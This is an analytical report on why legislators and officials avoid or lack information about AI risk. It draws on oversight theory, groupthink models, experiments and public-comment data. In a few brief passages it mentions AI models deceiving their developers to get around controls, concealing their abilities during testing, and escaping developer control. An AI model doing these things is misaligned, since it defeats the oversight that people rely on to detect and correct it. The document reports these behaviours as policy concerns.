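People who brief officials tend to think that information about AI risk has not reached them. Alfour believes that most policymakers have never heard of AGI, superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that other campaigners waste effort trying to persuade people when they should be informing them. The head of a French AI safety think tank agrees, after two years of meetings in Europe and at international institutions. They say that a large majority of the officials who organise AI summits or work on AI at the United Nations and the European Commission have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk, although some have had one and dismissed the idea. They estimate that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums had not taken even the first step towards understanding the problem.

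Both run organisations that would gain if funders believed them. But the ignorance they describe is plausible. Another advocate, quoted by García Martínez, met a member of Congress in early 2025 who did not know that experts cannot simply read what is happening inside a language model. Companies also get far more of ministers' time than their critics do. lgonza found 314 meetings about AI at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, with almost nine participants from industry for every one from outside it. An official could attend all of these meetings and hear little about losing control of AI.

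Campaigners may be partly responsible for how little officials hear about AI risk. Alfour recalls that experts warned him against mentioning extinction to politicians and advised him to discuss current problems instead. The French think tank declined to sign a joint submission to an international consultation because the text named no specific risk, even though most of the ten or so organisations behind it had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The drafters feared that officials would stop reading if it did. If they were wrong, as ControlAI's experience suggests, some officials remained uninformed because others expected them to avoid the information. That would also help explain why almost none of the submissions to a recent United Nations consultation discussed existential risk.

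Hearing the case may not be enough to persuade officials, however. The think tank's head found that Claude Mythos made officials more worried about cyberattacks, but that their concern went no further and many asked whether it was all just hype. These officials had received the information. They may have been protecting themselves from a larger worry, but their suspicion was reasonable because a company that sells AI gains from making it sound powerful.

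A more hopeful view became popular with some people in the field in late 2023, soon after President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. They argued that stories about AI disasters wrongly assumed that humanity would not pay attention. Most people, they reasoned, do not want AI to kill them, governments often listen to experts, and AI would improve gradually enough for everyone to see the problems coming. They expected regulation to become stricter as AI grew more powerful, and thought the greater danger was that governments would regulate badly. One proponent estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035.

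The record since then is mixed. The Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies in 2025 and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation, which Congress rejected, as Migineishvili and colleagues describe. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed restrictions on AI developers among the bills before Congress. States have been more active, passing 131 AI laws by 2024, compared with one in 2016, though these cover AI of every kind. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The law only partly meets the prediction, because it does not prescribe tests for such deception. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess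 and reduce serious risks.

Optimists were right that governments would notice AI and respond to visible incidents without waiting for campaigners, but too confident that rules would tighten steadily. After an election, the new administration reversed federal policy within 15 months of Biden's order, while AI systems were becoming more capable. This does not prove that anyone avoided information, since the administration openly regarded the old rules as a barrier to innovation.

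Some people who know the arguments well oppose early regulation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the second Trump administration, takes superintelligence fairly seriously. But he fears that hasty rules would be bad and hard to undo, and he distrusts the government's competence and motives enough to prefer light regulation for now. He wants stronger evidence before the government intervenes than people who think catastrophe is likely would require. Ball has weighed the information about AI risk against the risk that a government will use its powers badly, and legislators who agree with him may be just as well informed as those who want a ban.

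Ball has also suggested that some officials outside the United States have heard about AGI and choose to dismiss it. After a summit in Delhi, he observed that people in international policy circles considered it slightly impolite to discuss very powerful AI, because they associated it with American dominance. This is closer to motivated reasoning, since rejecting a forecast because of the forecaster's nationality doesn't involve assessing its merits. But it is not irrational to distrust a foreign industry with much to gain. Ball did change some minds in Delhi by bringing a report.

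Some critics suspect that people call for waiting for more evidence to put off acting, so these calls can be hard to interpret. One could judge legislators' sincerity by asking them in advance what result would change their minds, then seeing whether they look at it when it arrives.

### A briefing that legislators could refuse

Researchers could test which of these explanations is right with another email experiment, in which they invite American state legislators to a free 15-minute briefing on AI and randomly vary the description. One invitation would mention recent cases in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and the other would mention recent progress in keeping them under control. The briefing would cover both, so neither invitation would be misleading. The speaker, length and date would be the same in both. The speaker should come from an organisation that both parties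 trust, so that legislators do not decline the alarming version because they suspect it is part of a campaign.

The invitation would remove lack of contact as a cause, because any legislator who reads it knows that the information exists and is free. If she had stayed uninformed only because nobody had told her, she should be about as willing to accept one version as the other. The researchers would also need a short survey, some weeks before the invitation, to find out who already knew the main arguments for and against worrying about AI.

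| Explanation | Alarming invitation | Reassuring invitation | What those who decline already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of contact | Many accept | About as many accept | Little |
| Lack of time | Few accept | About as few accept | Little |
| Avoidance | Fewer accept | More accept | Enough to expect bad news |
| Informed disagreement | Few accept | About as few accept | They can explain both sides |

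Someone like Ball would probably decline both invitations because he has heard it all before, but he would probably accept if the researchers offered a new result, whether alarming or reassuring. A legislator who was avoiding bad news would accept only if she expected the result to be reassuring. More legislators might accept the alarming invitation than the other one, since voters expect them to deal with dangers, and that would be strong evidence against avoidance.

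The 7,300 state legislators are enough for a useful test. If they were split into four groups and a quarter accepted the briefing, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about four percentage points between any two groups. The test would be harder to run in Congress, because staff read most of the mail. An assistant might decline an alarming briefing to protect the member's time or mood, and the member might never learn of the offer. The researchers could record whether the member or an assistant replied and analyse the two cases separately.

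The other two groups would receive the same pair of invitations, plus a notice that the organisers would publish the names of everyone who attended. A legislator who dreads the content would decline the alarming briefing whether or not her attendance would be made public. One who would accept only if nobody will know is more likely to be worried about blame, because once the public knows she has heard a warning, she has to act on it or explain why she didn't. Some legislators might come only if they get credit for it. The experiment would still miss cases in which a whole legislature votes not to collect information, since no individual member then has an invitation to decline.

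ControlAI could run a simpler version at almost no cost, because it already emails hundreds of legislators. It would have to randomize the subject line and publish how many people replied and how many did not. So far it has deliberately told everyone the same thing. This is honest, but it means nobody can tell how mentioning extinction affects the response.

Attendance would still not measure misreading, which was the larger problem among the Danish councillors. At the end of the briefing, the researchers could show each legislator a table of serious failures at two groups of AI companies and ask which group had the lower failure rate. The table might list 75 failures in 300 product releases for one group and 30 in 180 for the other. Some legislators would see the groups labelled A and B. Others would see one group labelled as checked by government inspectors and the other as checking itself,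 with these labels switched for half of those legislators. If supporters and opponents of regulation did equally well with the A and B labels, but each made more mistakes when the figures contradicted their views, the researchers would have found bias among legislators who had accepted the invitation and listened to the whole briefing.

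## How much information avoidance can democratic oversight withstand?

Oversight of AI may work even if many citizens and some legislators avoid information about its risks, because democracies have long survived without a well-informed public. Few voters have ever known what tests a new drug must pass or how often inspectors examine a bridge, yet governments regulate both drugs and bridges.

### A few people who raise the alarm

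Political scientists have a standard explanation of how legislators keep control when they know so little. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, for example by inspecting a sample of an agency's decisions. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to notice problems and complain, and they step in when someone does. Congress did little patrolling, which critics saw as neglect, but McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms can be a better use of legislators' time.

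On this view, oversight needs only one outside expert to read an AI company's safety report, find a serious problem and tell the right committee. It matters little that most people will never read the report, or that voters rank AI below the cost of living.

But oversight still requires someone to watch agencies and someone to respond. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies often get less scrutiny than federal ones. They are generally less transparent, watchdog groups follow them less closely, and the state-level press is shrinking. This is a problem for AI because states have been more active than Congress in regulating it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know much more about procedures for controlling agencies than about when individual legislators decide to intervene. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a similar gap in the wider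 debate. Some scholars assume that expert officials will mislead legislators and others assume that oversight will stop them, but neither assumption is safe.

Fire alarms also work best when a problem has already hurt somebody. A man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error has good reason to complain. A model that conceals its abilities during testing may not have harmed anyone yet, so the alarm has to come from people who study the tests.

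### Ten watchers

Suppose ten people, such as employees, outside testers and journalists, are in a position to notice a dangerous test result, and each has an even chance of looking away. If they decide independently, all ten will look away in about one case in a thousand.

Now suppose the ten watchers share a motive that makes them all look away together 20 percent of the time. The rest of the time, each looks away independently with a probability of 37.5 percent, so each still looks away half the time overall. A survey would find the same rate of avoidance as before, but all ten would now miss the problem in about 20 percent of cases, roughly 200 times as often.

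| Watchers | How they look away | All miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half the time, independently | 0.1% |
| 10 | 80% of the time, independently | 11% |
| 10 | Half the time, including 20% all together | 20% |
| 20 | Half the time, including 20% all together | 20% |
| 10, plus one outsider | As above, but the outsider looks away half the time for reasons of her own | 10% |

Oversight by ten lazy watchers with nothing in common is safer than oversight by ten fairly diligent ones who share a blind spot. Doubling the number of watchers who share the blind spot doesn't remove it, but adding one person who doesn't share it halves the risk. We therefore learn little from counting the organisations that monitor AI companies unless we also know how many of them depend on the same funders, access or hopes for the technology.

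Having many people watch offers no protection when every warning has to pass through one person. If a committee chair ignores a third of the warnings she receives, oversight will fail at least a third of the time.

### How denial spreads

People with the same employer or political party can share a reason to avoid information. People may also avoid it because others do. The economist Roland Bénabou showed in *Groupthink* (2013) how this could happen even if nobody imitates anyone or cares about fitting in. In his model, a person is more tempted to deny bad news when other people's denial makes the news worse.

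Suppose a team is building an AI product that initially has a 90 percent chance of being sound. If everyone works on it, each member gains 10 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is dangerous. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from a member's own work and the rest from her colleagues' work. Working lowers her payoff by 1. While she waits for the outcome, she also feels hope or dread worth a quarter of the gain or loss she expects.

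A warning then arrives that the product is dangerous. Each member can face it and stop working, or dismiss it and carry on.

| | She faces the warning | She dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues face it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Her colleagues dismiss it | −10 | −9 |

If her colleagues face the warning, the project stops and she has nothing to dread. Dismissing it would give her hope worth 2.5, but her own work would cost her 1 and do her 2 units of harm. If her colleagues dismiss the warning, they will do her 8 units of harm whatever she does. Facing that fact adds 2 units of dread. By joining them she loses 11, but in the meantime she enjoys hope worth 2. (Her hope is a little weaker here because someone who habitually dismisses warnings has less reason to trust her own optimism.)

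She therefore does best to copy her colleagues in either case, and the same team with the same warning could settle into realism or denial. Bénabou's general condition for this, given the right strength of feeling, is

(1 − q)(G + L) < (1 − a)L

Here q is the chance of good news, G is the gain if the project is sound, L is the loss if it is dangerous, and a is the share of the outcome that depends on a person's own work. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 8. Denial can develop more easily when people's outcomes depend heavily on one another and when danger initially seemed unlikely.

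The effect reverses when other people's optimism is useful. If a footballer's teammates refuse to believe they are losing, his prospects improve, so he finds the score easier to face. Denial by some people therefore makes others less prone to it.

According to Bénabou, shared denial is most likely in projects where people cannot easily leave and the technology is new, complex and likely to pay off, but has a small chance of ending in disaster. Frontier AI fits this description well, at least for those who think disaster is possible but unlikely. He also finds that denial tends to spread from the top down. Staff can lose their jobs because of their manager's mistakes, while their own mistakes harm her less, so they have more reason to adopt her view of the risks than she has to adopt theirs.

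The real cases he cites come mostly from official inquiries and histories written after disasters such as the space shuttle accidents and the collapse of Enron, when the outcome was known. A study by Cheng and colleagues of people who worked in mortgage finance before the 2008 crisis provides better evidence. Mid-level managers in the field were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. If they had privately expected a crash and kept quiet to protect their bonuses, they would hardly have bought houses then.

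Bénabou's model also explains why a group might protect dissenters whom it will later want to silence. Once people have invested in a comfortable belief, they may all prefer not to hear warnings against it. They can be better off if they agree beforehand to protect free speech, an independent press and whistle-blowers, because people gain less by burying bad news when they know it will resurface.

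### An experiment with screams

Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, tested whether ignorance is contagious. They put 465 people in Nottingham into groups of about 27. A lottery decided whether each group would hear four minutes of human screams or nothing through their headphones at the end of the session. Participants could learn the result immediately or wait until the end. Each person who chose to learn it immediately lowered the volume of any screams for the whole group by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

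Before participants chose whether to avoid the information, the researchers told some groups that 80 percent of people in an earlier group had avoided it, and others that 20 percent had. Both figures came from real pilot sessions. The higher figure raised the avoidance rate participants expected in their own group from 37 to 59 percent, and raised actual avoidance from 24 to 33 percent.

Conformity alone could produce the same result, so the researchers also asked participants how happy they would feel after each possible discovery. Those who expected many avoiders thought they would feel worse if they learned that screams were coming, but no different if they learned that the session would be quiet. Bénabou's theory predicts this pattern. Someone who only wanted to fit in would have no reason to distinguish between good and bad news.

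The evidence for contagion is modest. The difference between 24 and 33 percent only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the researchers assigned the messages to 17 whole sessions rather than to individual participants. One or two unusual sessions could therefore have influenced the result more than the p-value suggests.

The effect was also too small to cause runaway avoidance. A 10-point rise in expected avoidance led to about a 5-point rise in actual avoidance. If this rate held generally and people's expectations kept up with actual avoidance, a shock that made 10 percent of a group avoid information would lead another 5 percent to do the same, then 2.5 percent, and so on, until the total levelled off at 20 percent, twice the initial share.

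Participants differed widely around the average. The researchers asked each participant what she would do if none of the others avoided the information, if 20 percent did, and so on up to 100 percent.

| Type | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always looks | 42% |
| Looks away if enough others do | 21% |
| Looks away if few enough others do | 19% |
| Never looks | 9% |
| No clear pattern | 9% |

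Fire-alarm oversight benefits from people of the third type, who make ignorance self-limiting because they start looking when others stop. It also benefits from people who always look. If ten watchers were drawn at random from this population, the chance of including at least one such person would be more than 99 percent.

In practice, however, overseers aren't selected at random. A company might drive out employees who keep asking about test results, and a party might keep awkward members off a committee. In Sonderegger and colleagues' simulations, a group made up only of people who avoid information when enough others do could end in universal ignorance or universal awareness. When 30 percent of the group were instead people who always avoid information, it ended in universal ignorance 75 percent of the time, and at 50 percent it always did.

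The experiment is also relevant to the idea that citizens with little influence will avoid information whenever it makes them slightly uneasy. Each participant controlled only a small part of a shared harm, yet 71 percent chose to find out. But finding out took no effort and automatically lowered the volume, whereas a citizen who reads about AI risk would still have to act on it.

### When a group votes not to know

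A committee can also collectively choose ignorance, even if none of its members is afraid of the facts. Ginzburg and Guerra (2017), in *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss*, give the example of three members, Anna, Bob and Claire, who must vote on a reform. Its effects depend on whether they are in situation X or situation Y, which are equally likely. If they reject the reform, everyone gets a payoff of 0.

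| | Reform in X | Reform in Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Bob | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claire | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Suppose they could find out for free which situation they are in. If it is X, Bob and Claire reject the reform, and if it is Y, Anna and Claire reject it. If nobody finds out, the reform passes because Anna and Bob both expect to gain. Anna and Bob therefore vote against finding out. Claire loses 3, which is more than Anna and Bob together expect to gain.

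In general, some members always support the reform, some always oppose it, some support it only in X, and some support it only in Y. If the last two groups are closer in size than the first two, the decision will be the same whatever the facts are. A majority then gains nothing from learning the facts and may lose a decision it prefers. In an experiment by Ginzburg and Guerra, people voted in three-member committees with real payoffs. Committees were about 30 percentage points less likely to choose to learn the facts when this condition held.

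The rule implies that legislatures will be more willing to investigate some AI risks than others. Suppose a hundred legislators are voting on strict limits for the most powerful models. Twenty-five always support limits, 35 always oppose them, and 40 would support them only if tests showed serious danger. Nobody wants limits only if the models are safe. The uncommitted members therefore split 40 to 0, far more unevenly than the committed members' 35 to 25, so the legislature should vote to see the tests.

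Now suppose the bill would bring AI into government offices, and a study could show whether the job losses would fall in the north or the south. Thirty-five northern members would support the bill only if the south lost the jobs, and 35 southern members would support it only if the north did. Another ten always support the bill, and 20 always oppose it. After the study, the bill would fail by 55 votes to 45 whatever the study found. Without the study, the northerners and southerners may all think the bill is worth the risk, and then those 70 members have reason to block the study. Members are therefore more likely to remain collectively ignorant about whom AI will harm than about dangers that everyone would want to prevent.

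Ginzburg and Guerra show that rules forcing a legislature to take time over a bill are most valuable when a minority has a lot at stake, as Claire does. With AI, that minority might be people whose occupation is about to disappear.

Individual politicians can also profit from ignorance. In *Clueless Politicians*, Cotton and Li (2016) model two interest groups that use campaign contributions to compete for a politician's support. If she doesn't know which policy is better, she sides with whichever group offers more, so they bid against each other. If she knows that one policy is better, its supporters can win her vote with a smaller contribution.

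Suppose a reform's supporters and opponents would each pay a politician up to 10, and the reform is equally likely to be good or bad for her. Her stake is the size of that gain or loss. If she remains uninformed, she collects 10. If her stake is 4 and she knows the reform is good for her, she needs only 6 from its supporters and ends up with 10, counting her gain from the reform. If she knows it is bad for her, she needs only 6 from its opponents and ends up with 6. Being informed therefore leaves her with an average of 8. She does better uninformed unless her stake exceeds 20, when choosing the right policy is worth more to her than the payment she would collect.

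This suggests that politicians will inform themselves about AI if it begins to decide elections, and that until then they may gain by staying vague about technical matters such as who is liable when a model causes harm. Cotton and Li add that limits on contributions reduce the reward for ignorance, but their argument is theoretical. They note that contributions from political action committees to members of Congress rose from $158.6 million to $441.7 million between 1980 and 2010 while Congress cut its research staff, but much else changed in that period.

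### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

In 1995, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created to advise it on new technology. The office had produced some 750 studies since the 1970s, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that set it up.

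The office's closure looks like avoidance. Members knew what it did and could read its reports for free. Some of those reports had been unwelcome, particularly those in the 1980s that criticized President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space.

Budget cuts are a simpler explanation. Republicans had just won control of both houses after promising smaller government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. They did not single out the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for cuts. By Cotton and Li's figures, the staff of the Congressional Research Service fell from 849 to 679 between 1980 and 2010, and that of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, from 5,196 to 3,350. But those two offices survived. The OTA cost only about $20 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on the legislative branch, so closing it saved little. It may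 have been a convenient symbol, because a party can boast more about abolishing a small office than about trimming a large one. Critics also complained that its studies arrived too late to be useful and that other bodies could do the work.

Partisan distrust probably mattered too, since some Republicans thought the office leaned towards the Democrats. But party loyalty can't fully explain its closure, because a Republican, Amo Houghton, led the attempt to save it, and the House at one point voted to continue its work inside another office.

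Legislators are more likely to replace an adviser they distrust than one whose advice they dread. Congress eventually found a replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment in the Government Accountability Office, which began carrying out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The long delay suggests that many members did not miss the old office much, but they may have been indifferent to its advice rather than afraid of it. Cost-cutting and distrust seem enough to explain the closure, and there is little sign that members feared what the office might report next.

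Whatever the motive, the closure shows how a single decision can affect everyone responsible for oversight at once. Members of both parties had relied on the office, and they all lost it on the same day. Legislators elected later could not choose whether to read its reports, because there were none.

### Reasons not to know

Some of the motives for ignorance that Hertwig and Engel listed are respectable. In *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2021) argues that even the less respectable ones can be rational for an individual voter. He attributes much of what voters get wrong about dangers such as climate change to the downsides of knowing the truth, rather than to the effort of learning it (rational ignorance).

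Williams argues that saving effort doesn't fully explain voters' ignorance. If it did, their mistakes should scatter randomly around the truth, but they often lean in one direction, and many misinformed people follow politics closely and hold their views passionately. Americans who score highest on tests of careful reasoning are also the most divided over climate change. Williams draws on the work of Dan Kahan, who argues that opinions on the climate have become signs of political loyalty. A voter's mistaken view of the climate changes nothing, but she may lose friends if she contradicts them. Ignorance is therefore sensible for each person, even though the combined result is, in Williams's words, "socially catastrophic".

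Williams acknowledges a rival explanation from the philosopher Neil Levy. People have to take most of their scientific beliefs on trust, and they tend to trust their own side. Two groups that listen to different people will come to disagree even if nobody is avoiding information.

Williams also says that knowledge brings almost no benefit to even an altruistic voter. This goes too far, as the earlier example of the public-spirited voter showed.

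Party loyalty would give many watchers, but not all, the same motive to look away. If Republicans ignored a problem because it embarrassed their side, Democrats would have extra reason to look for it, although Republican legislators might then dismiss the warning because it came from Democrats. A motive that both parties share, such as the hope that AI will bring economic growth or an advantage over China, is a greater danger.

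Williams's defence of ignorance is much weaker for a person in office. A minister or committee chair can change the outcome, so she can't say that her ignorance makes no difference. Knowledge may also hurt her more than it would a voter, because she could lose her party's support as well as her friends. That helps to explain why she might avoid the information, but she accepted the job, and other people suffer most of the harm if she does it badly.

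Impartiality is a better reason for avoiding information. Officials might judge safety tests more fairly if they did not know which company built each model. Danish councillors read figures more accurately when they could not see which supplier was public and which was private. But this justifies hiding only the company's name, not the test results.

Someone who reads about possible catastrophes every day may also become exhausted or numb, and would be right to take a break. An official who needs one can hand the file to a colleague. A patient who declines a genetic test has no duty to hand the matter to someone else, since the result would mainly concern her own life.

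Division of labour excuses more ignorance in public life than anything else does. *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* treats knowledge as something that can be held in other people's minds and in objects such as records, so the question becomes how a group distributes knowledge and the power to decide, rather than what one person knows. A minister who has never read a model's test results may still be doing her job well if someone in her department has read them and can reach her when they are bad. She has no such excuse if she cannot name that person, or if she has let her staff know that she would rather not hear from them.

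Williams doubts that more information will help people whose ignorance is motivated, and he recommends reducing what they stand to lose by knowing. Respected members of a group can show others that they can accept an awkward fact and still belong. Campaigners can also avoid tying a problem to a single solution, since people tend to deny problems whose solutions they dislike. A legislator who opposes heavy regulation might be more willing to hear that AI systems deceive their testers if the briefing also covered insurance, liability and technical research. For the same reason, ControlAI's practice of mentioning possible actions early should work best when those actions include one the legislator would be willing to support.

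## Do public comment processes bring unwelcome information about AI to officials?

Officials who would not look for bad news about AI may still receive it if they have to ask the public for comments and answer them. Anyone could then use the comment process to warn them about a problem. But people may not write in, they may leave out what they think officials don't want to hear, and officials may not use what they receive.

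### How a comment process works

Since 1946, the United States has required federal agencies to invite comments on most new rules. Before then, the government could inform people through its official journal, the Federal Register, but had not set up a way for them to reply (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025, *Lost in Translation*).

Suppose an agency wants hospitals to test their AI diagnosis tools once a year. It publishes a draft rule with its reasons and gives anyone a month or two to respond. A nurse writes that the tools change with every software update, so a yearly test would miss most faults. The agency may disagree with her, but it has to explain why when it publishes the final rule. If it ignores her point, someone affected by the rule can sue, and a court can send the rule back to the agency.

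The agency has to answer only significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. It doesn't treat comments as votes, so the nurse's argument carries more legal weight than ten thousand letters that say only that AI is bad.

In a request for information, an agency asks questions without proposing a rule, and it has no duty to respond to the comments it receives. The US government used this procedure for its 2024 consultation on openly available AI models and its 2025 consultation on a national AI plan.

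### Telling avoidance from lack of time

Officials may leave a letter unopened because they are busy or because they fear its contents. The table gives a test for each stage at which a comment process can lose information.

| What goes wrong | Sign of avoidance | Sign of something else |
|---|---|---|
| People never comment | Fewer finish a short form if its first page describes harms than if it describes benefits | Equally few finish either version |
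| Commenters leave things out | They name a danger in a confidential annex but not in the published text | They leave it out of both |
| Officials don't use the answers | They answer critical comments less often than supportive ones of the same length and quality | They answer both equally rarely |

The commenters in the second row know about the danger but keep quiet because they expect officials to avoid hearing about it.

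The third test compares how often officials answer supportive and critical comments, regardless of whether they agree with them. If they have time to answer only 30 of every 100 comments, they should answer about 30 percent of each kind. If they answered 45 percent of supportive comments and 15 percent of critical ones, lack of time could not explain the difference. Officials can also avoid bad news by never asking for it, which leaves no comments to compare. In that case, earlier drafts of the questions would be better evidence, particularly if someone deleted a question about harms after a colleague warned that the answers would be awkward.

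Nobody seems to have run these tests on a consultation about AI, so the evidence is indirect.

### Who writes in

Aaronson and Moreno, of George Washington University, compared consultations on AI in three countries that publish the comments they receive. They listed the respondents and sorted them by how they described themselves. They also looked at how each government publicised its consultation, what background material it provided and whether it showed that it had used the comments. The figures per million people in the table use approximate populations.

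| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical AI | Openly available models |
| Time to comment | Two months | Nine days | Five weeks |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Submissions per million people | 19 | 1.4 | 1 |

The American request contained 52 sub-questions, many of them technical, under nine main questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused. Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and did not link to it from the call for comments. One respondent complained that it was hard to find.

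Turnout was tiny everywhere, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because most people had probably never heard of the consultations. Australians were about 20 times as likely to respond as Americans, and a difference in fear of the subject is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The Australian government gave people more time to respond and also held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. While the consultation was open, an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that this scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment, in which case bad news about a government algorithm increased participation.

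People may also think commenting is pointless. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32 percent of people on average thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Someone who stays silent for this reason is saving effort, as a rationally ignorant voter does.

George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) states that most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders. This fits Colombia, where 58 percent of submissions came from academia, but in the United States 74 percent came from individuals. Some of these individuals were probably insiders, since one anonymous commenter gave their profession as "systems engineer".

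The comments had little visible effect. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but the roadmap did not show where. The American agency's report mentioned the comments without explaining how they had influenced it. Australia did more. Five months after its consultation closed, it published a response that matched people's concerns to planned measures, and it set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards.

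Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which replied to points from particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. The study also relies on what governments chose to document, so it could miss an official who was persuaded by a comment but never mentioned it, or who kept a draft unchanged because most commenters liked it.

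Still, governments rarely show that they have used comments on AI. In an earlier study, *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Adam Zable examined 68 countries and the European Union. By October 2022, 43 of them had an AI strategy and 13 had openly invited comments on it, but only four provided evidence that the comments had helped shape the final text.

### Ten thousand comments on an American plan

The 2025 request for information sought comments on a plan with a narrow purpose. According to NITRD, the federal technology research programme that published the responses, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Anyone who thought AI should develop more slowly had to begin by disputing that purpose.

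Thousands of people sent criticism despite the narrow frame. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, used AI to sort all 10,068 submissions. About 93 percent came from individuals, and about 95 percent of those concerned AI and copyright, often its effects on artists. Most of the criticism came from people who felt that AI companies had already taken something from them. As with other fire alarms, harms that had not yet affected anyone had fewer people to report them.

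Organisations were more likely than individuals to propose ways of studying future dangers. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations, and 605 of the recommendations (about 13 percent) were about gathering evidence of AI's risks. Frontier AI developers tended to avoid that topic, although they know more than anyone else about how their models behave. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) similarly found that hardly anyone in the industry argued for safety measures, with Anthropic a notable exception.

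The developers may have feared that talk of risk would bring regulation, or they may simply have answered the question, which was about keeping America dominant. Researchers could investigate this by comparing these comments with what the same companies told a government that had asked about dangers and benefits in equal detail.

The two analyses used very different standards to decide which comments were worth counting. IFP judged over 90 percent of the individual submissions, more than 8,000, to be extremely short, negative and without substance. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 of all the submissions as unserious, off-topic or too vague. They kept 463 that made no detailed recommendations but expressed deep distrust of AI, often describing its use of creative work as theft. An official who adopted IFP's standard could set aside most of the unwelcome comments and still truthfully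 report that she had considered every substantive one.

The final plan followed the industry's wishes more closely than the artists'. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the plan does not mention copyright. The plan also contains no new privacy protections and no clear rules for high-risk uses of AI, although many organisations had asked for them. It does support research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

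This doesn't show that officials avoided the comments. When President Trump announced the plan, he argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation, so he evidently knew about the artists' complaint and rejected it. The plan's resemblance to the industry's comments also doesn't show that they influenced it, since the administration had announced its goal of AI dominance before it asked for comments.

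Canada's government received even more comments and used AI to summarise them. Its 2025 consultation drew more than 64,600 answers from about 11,300 participants. The summary listed attracting AI talent first and spreading the use of AI second, but did not report how many people held each view. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit journalists searched the answers for groups of related words. They found language about harms in 34.6 percent of entries, economic benefits in 35.6 percent, and productivity in only 21 percent.

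BetaKit's figures are rough because a word search can't distinguish a worried comment from one that calls AI ethical. But the journalists could check the summary only because the government had published all the answers. Publishing them makes it riskier for an official to play down criticism, because anyone with a simple program can count it.

### What commenters leave out

The United Nations received 1,534 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, searched them for exact words and reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that "cyber" appeared in 518 submissions and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that many submissions discussed the danger of takeover in other words, and had an AI model read all of them. CeSIA's head then used another model to re-examine 64 submissions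 that the think tank's software had tagged as discussing AI pursuing its own goals.

| What they looked for | How | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | Exact match | 518 | 34% |
| Loss of control or similar concerns | AI model read every submission | 108 | 7% |
| Biological risks | Exact match | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | Exact match | 15 | 1% |
| Human extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | AI model re-read 64 tagged submissions | About 9 | 0.6% |
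| "Takeover" | Exact match | 1 | 0.1% |

About 7 percent of the submissions raised the possibility of people losing control of AI, while fewer than 1 percent seem to have said outright that this could end in extinction or near-extinction. The figure of nine may be slightly low, because some of the 108 submissions may not have been among the 64 the think tank checked.

CeSIA's head thinks that many organisations censor themselves. The main evidence is the joint submission described earlier. It referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. An official could agree with every sentence without learning what the ten or so organisations were worried about.

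The pressure to sound respectable apparently affects even people who campaign against it. CeSIA, a think tank that sent its own submission instead of signing, had removed the page about risks from its website. Its head now regards that as a mistake. Another reader pointed out that CeSIA's public summary of its submission listed biological risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and child safety, among other risks, but not loss of control.

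But self-censorship on this scale cannot explain why there were so few explicit warnings of extinction. If all ten organisations had written to the United Nations separately and warned of extinction, the number would have risen only from about 9 to about 19, or 1.2 percent of the total. Extinction would rival cyberattacks as a concern only if hundreds of organisations were hiding the same fear.

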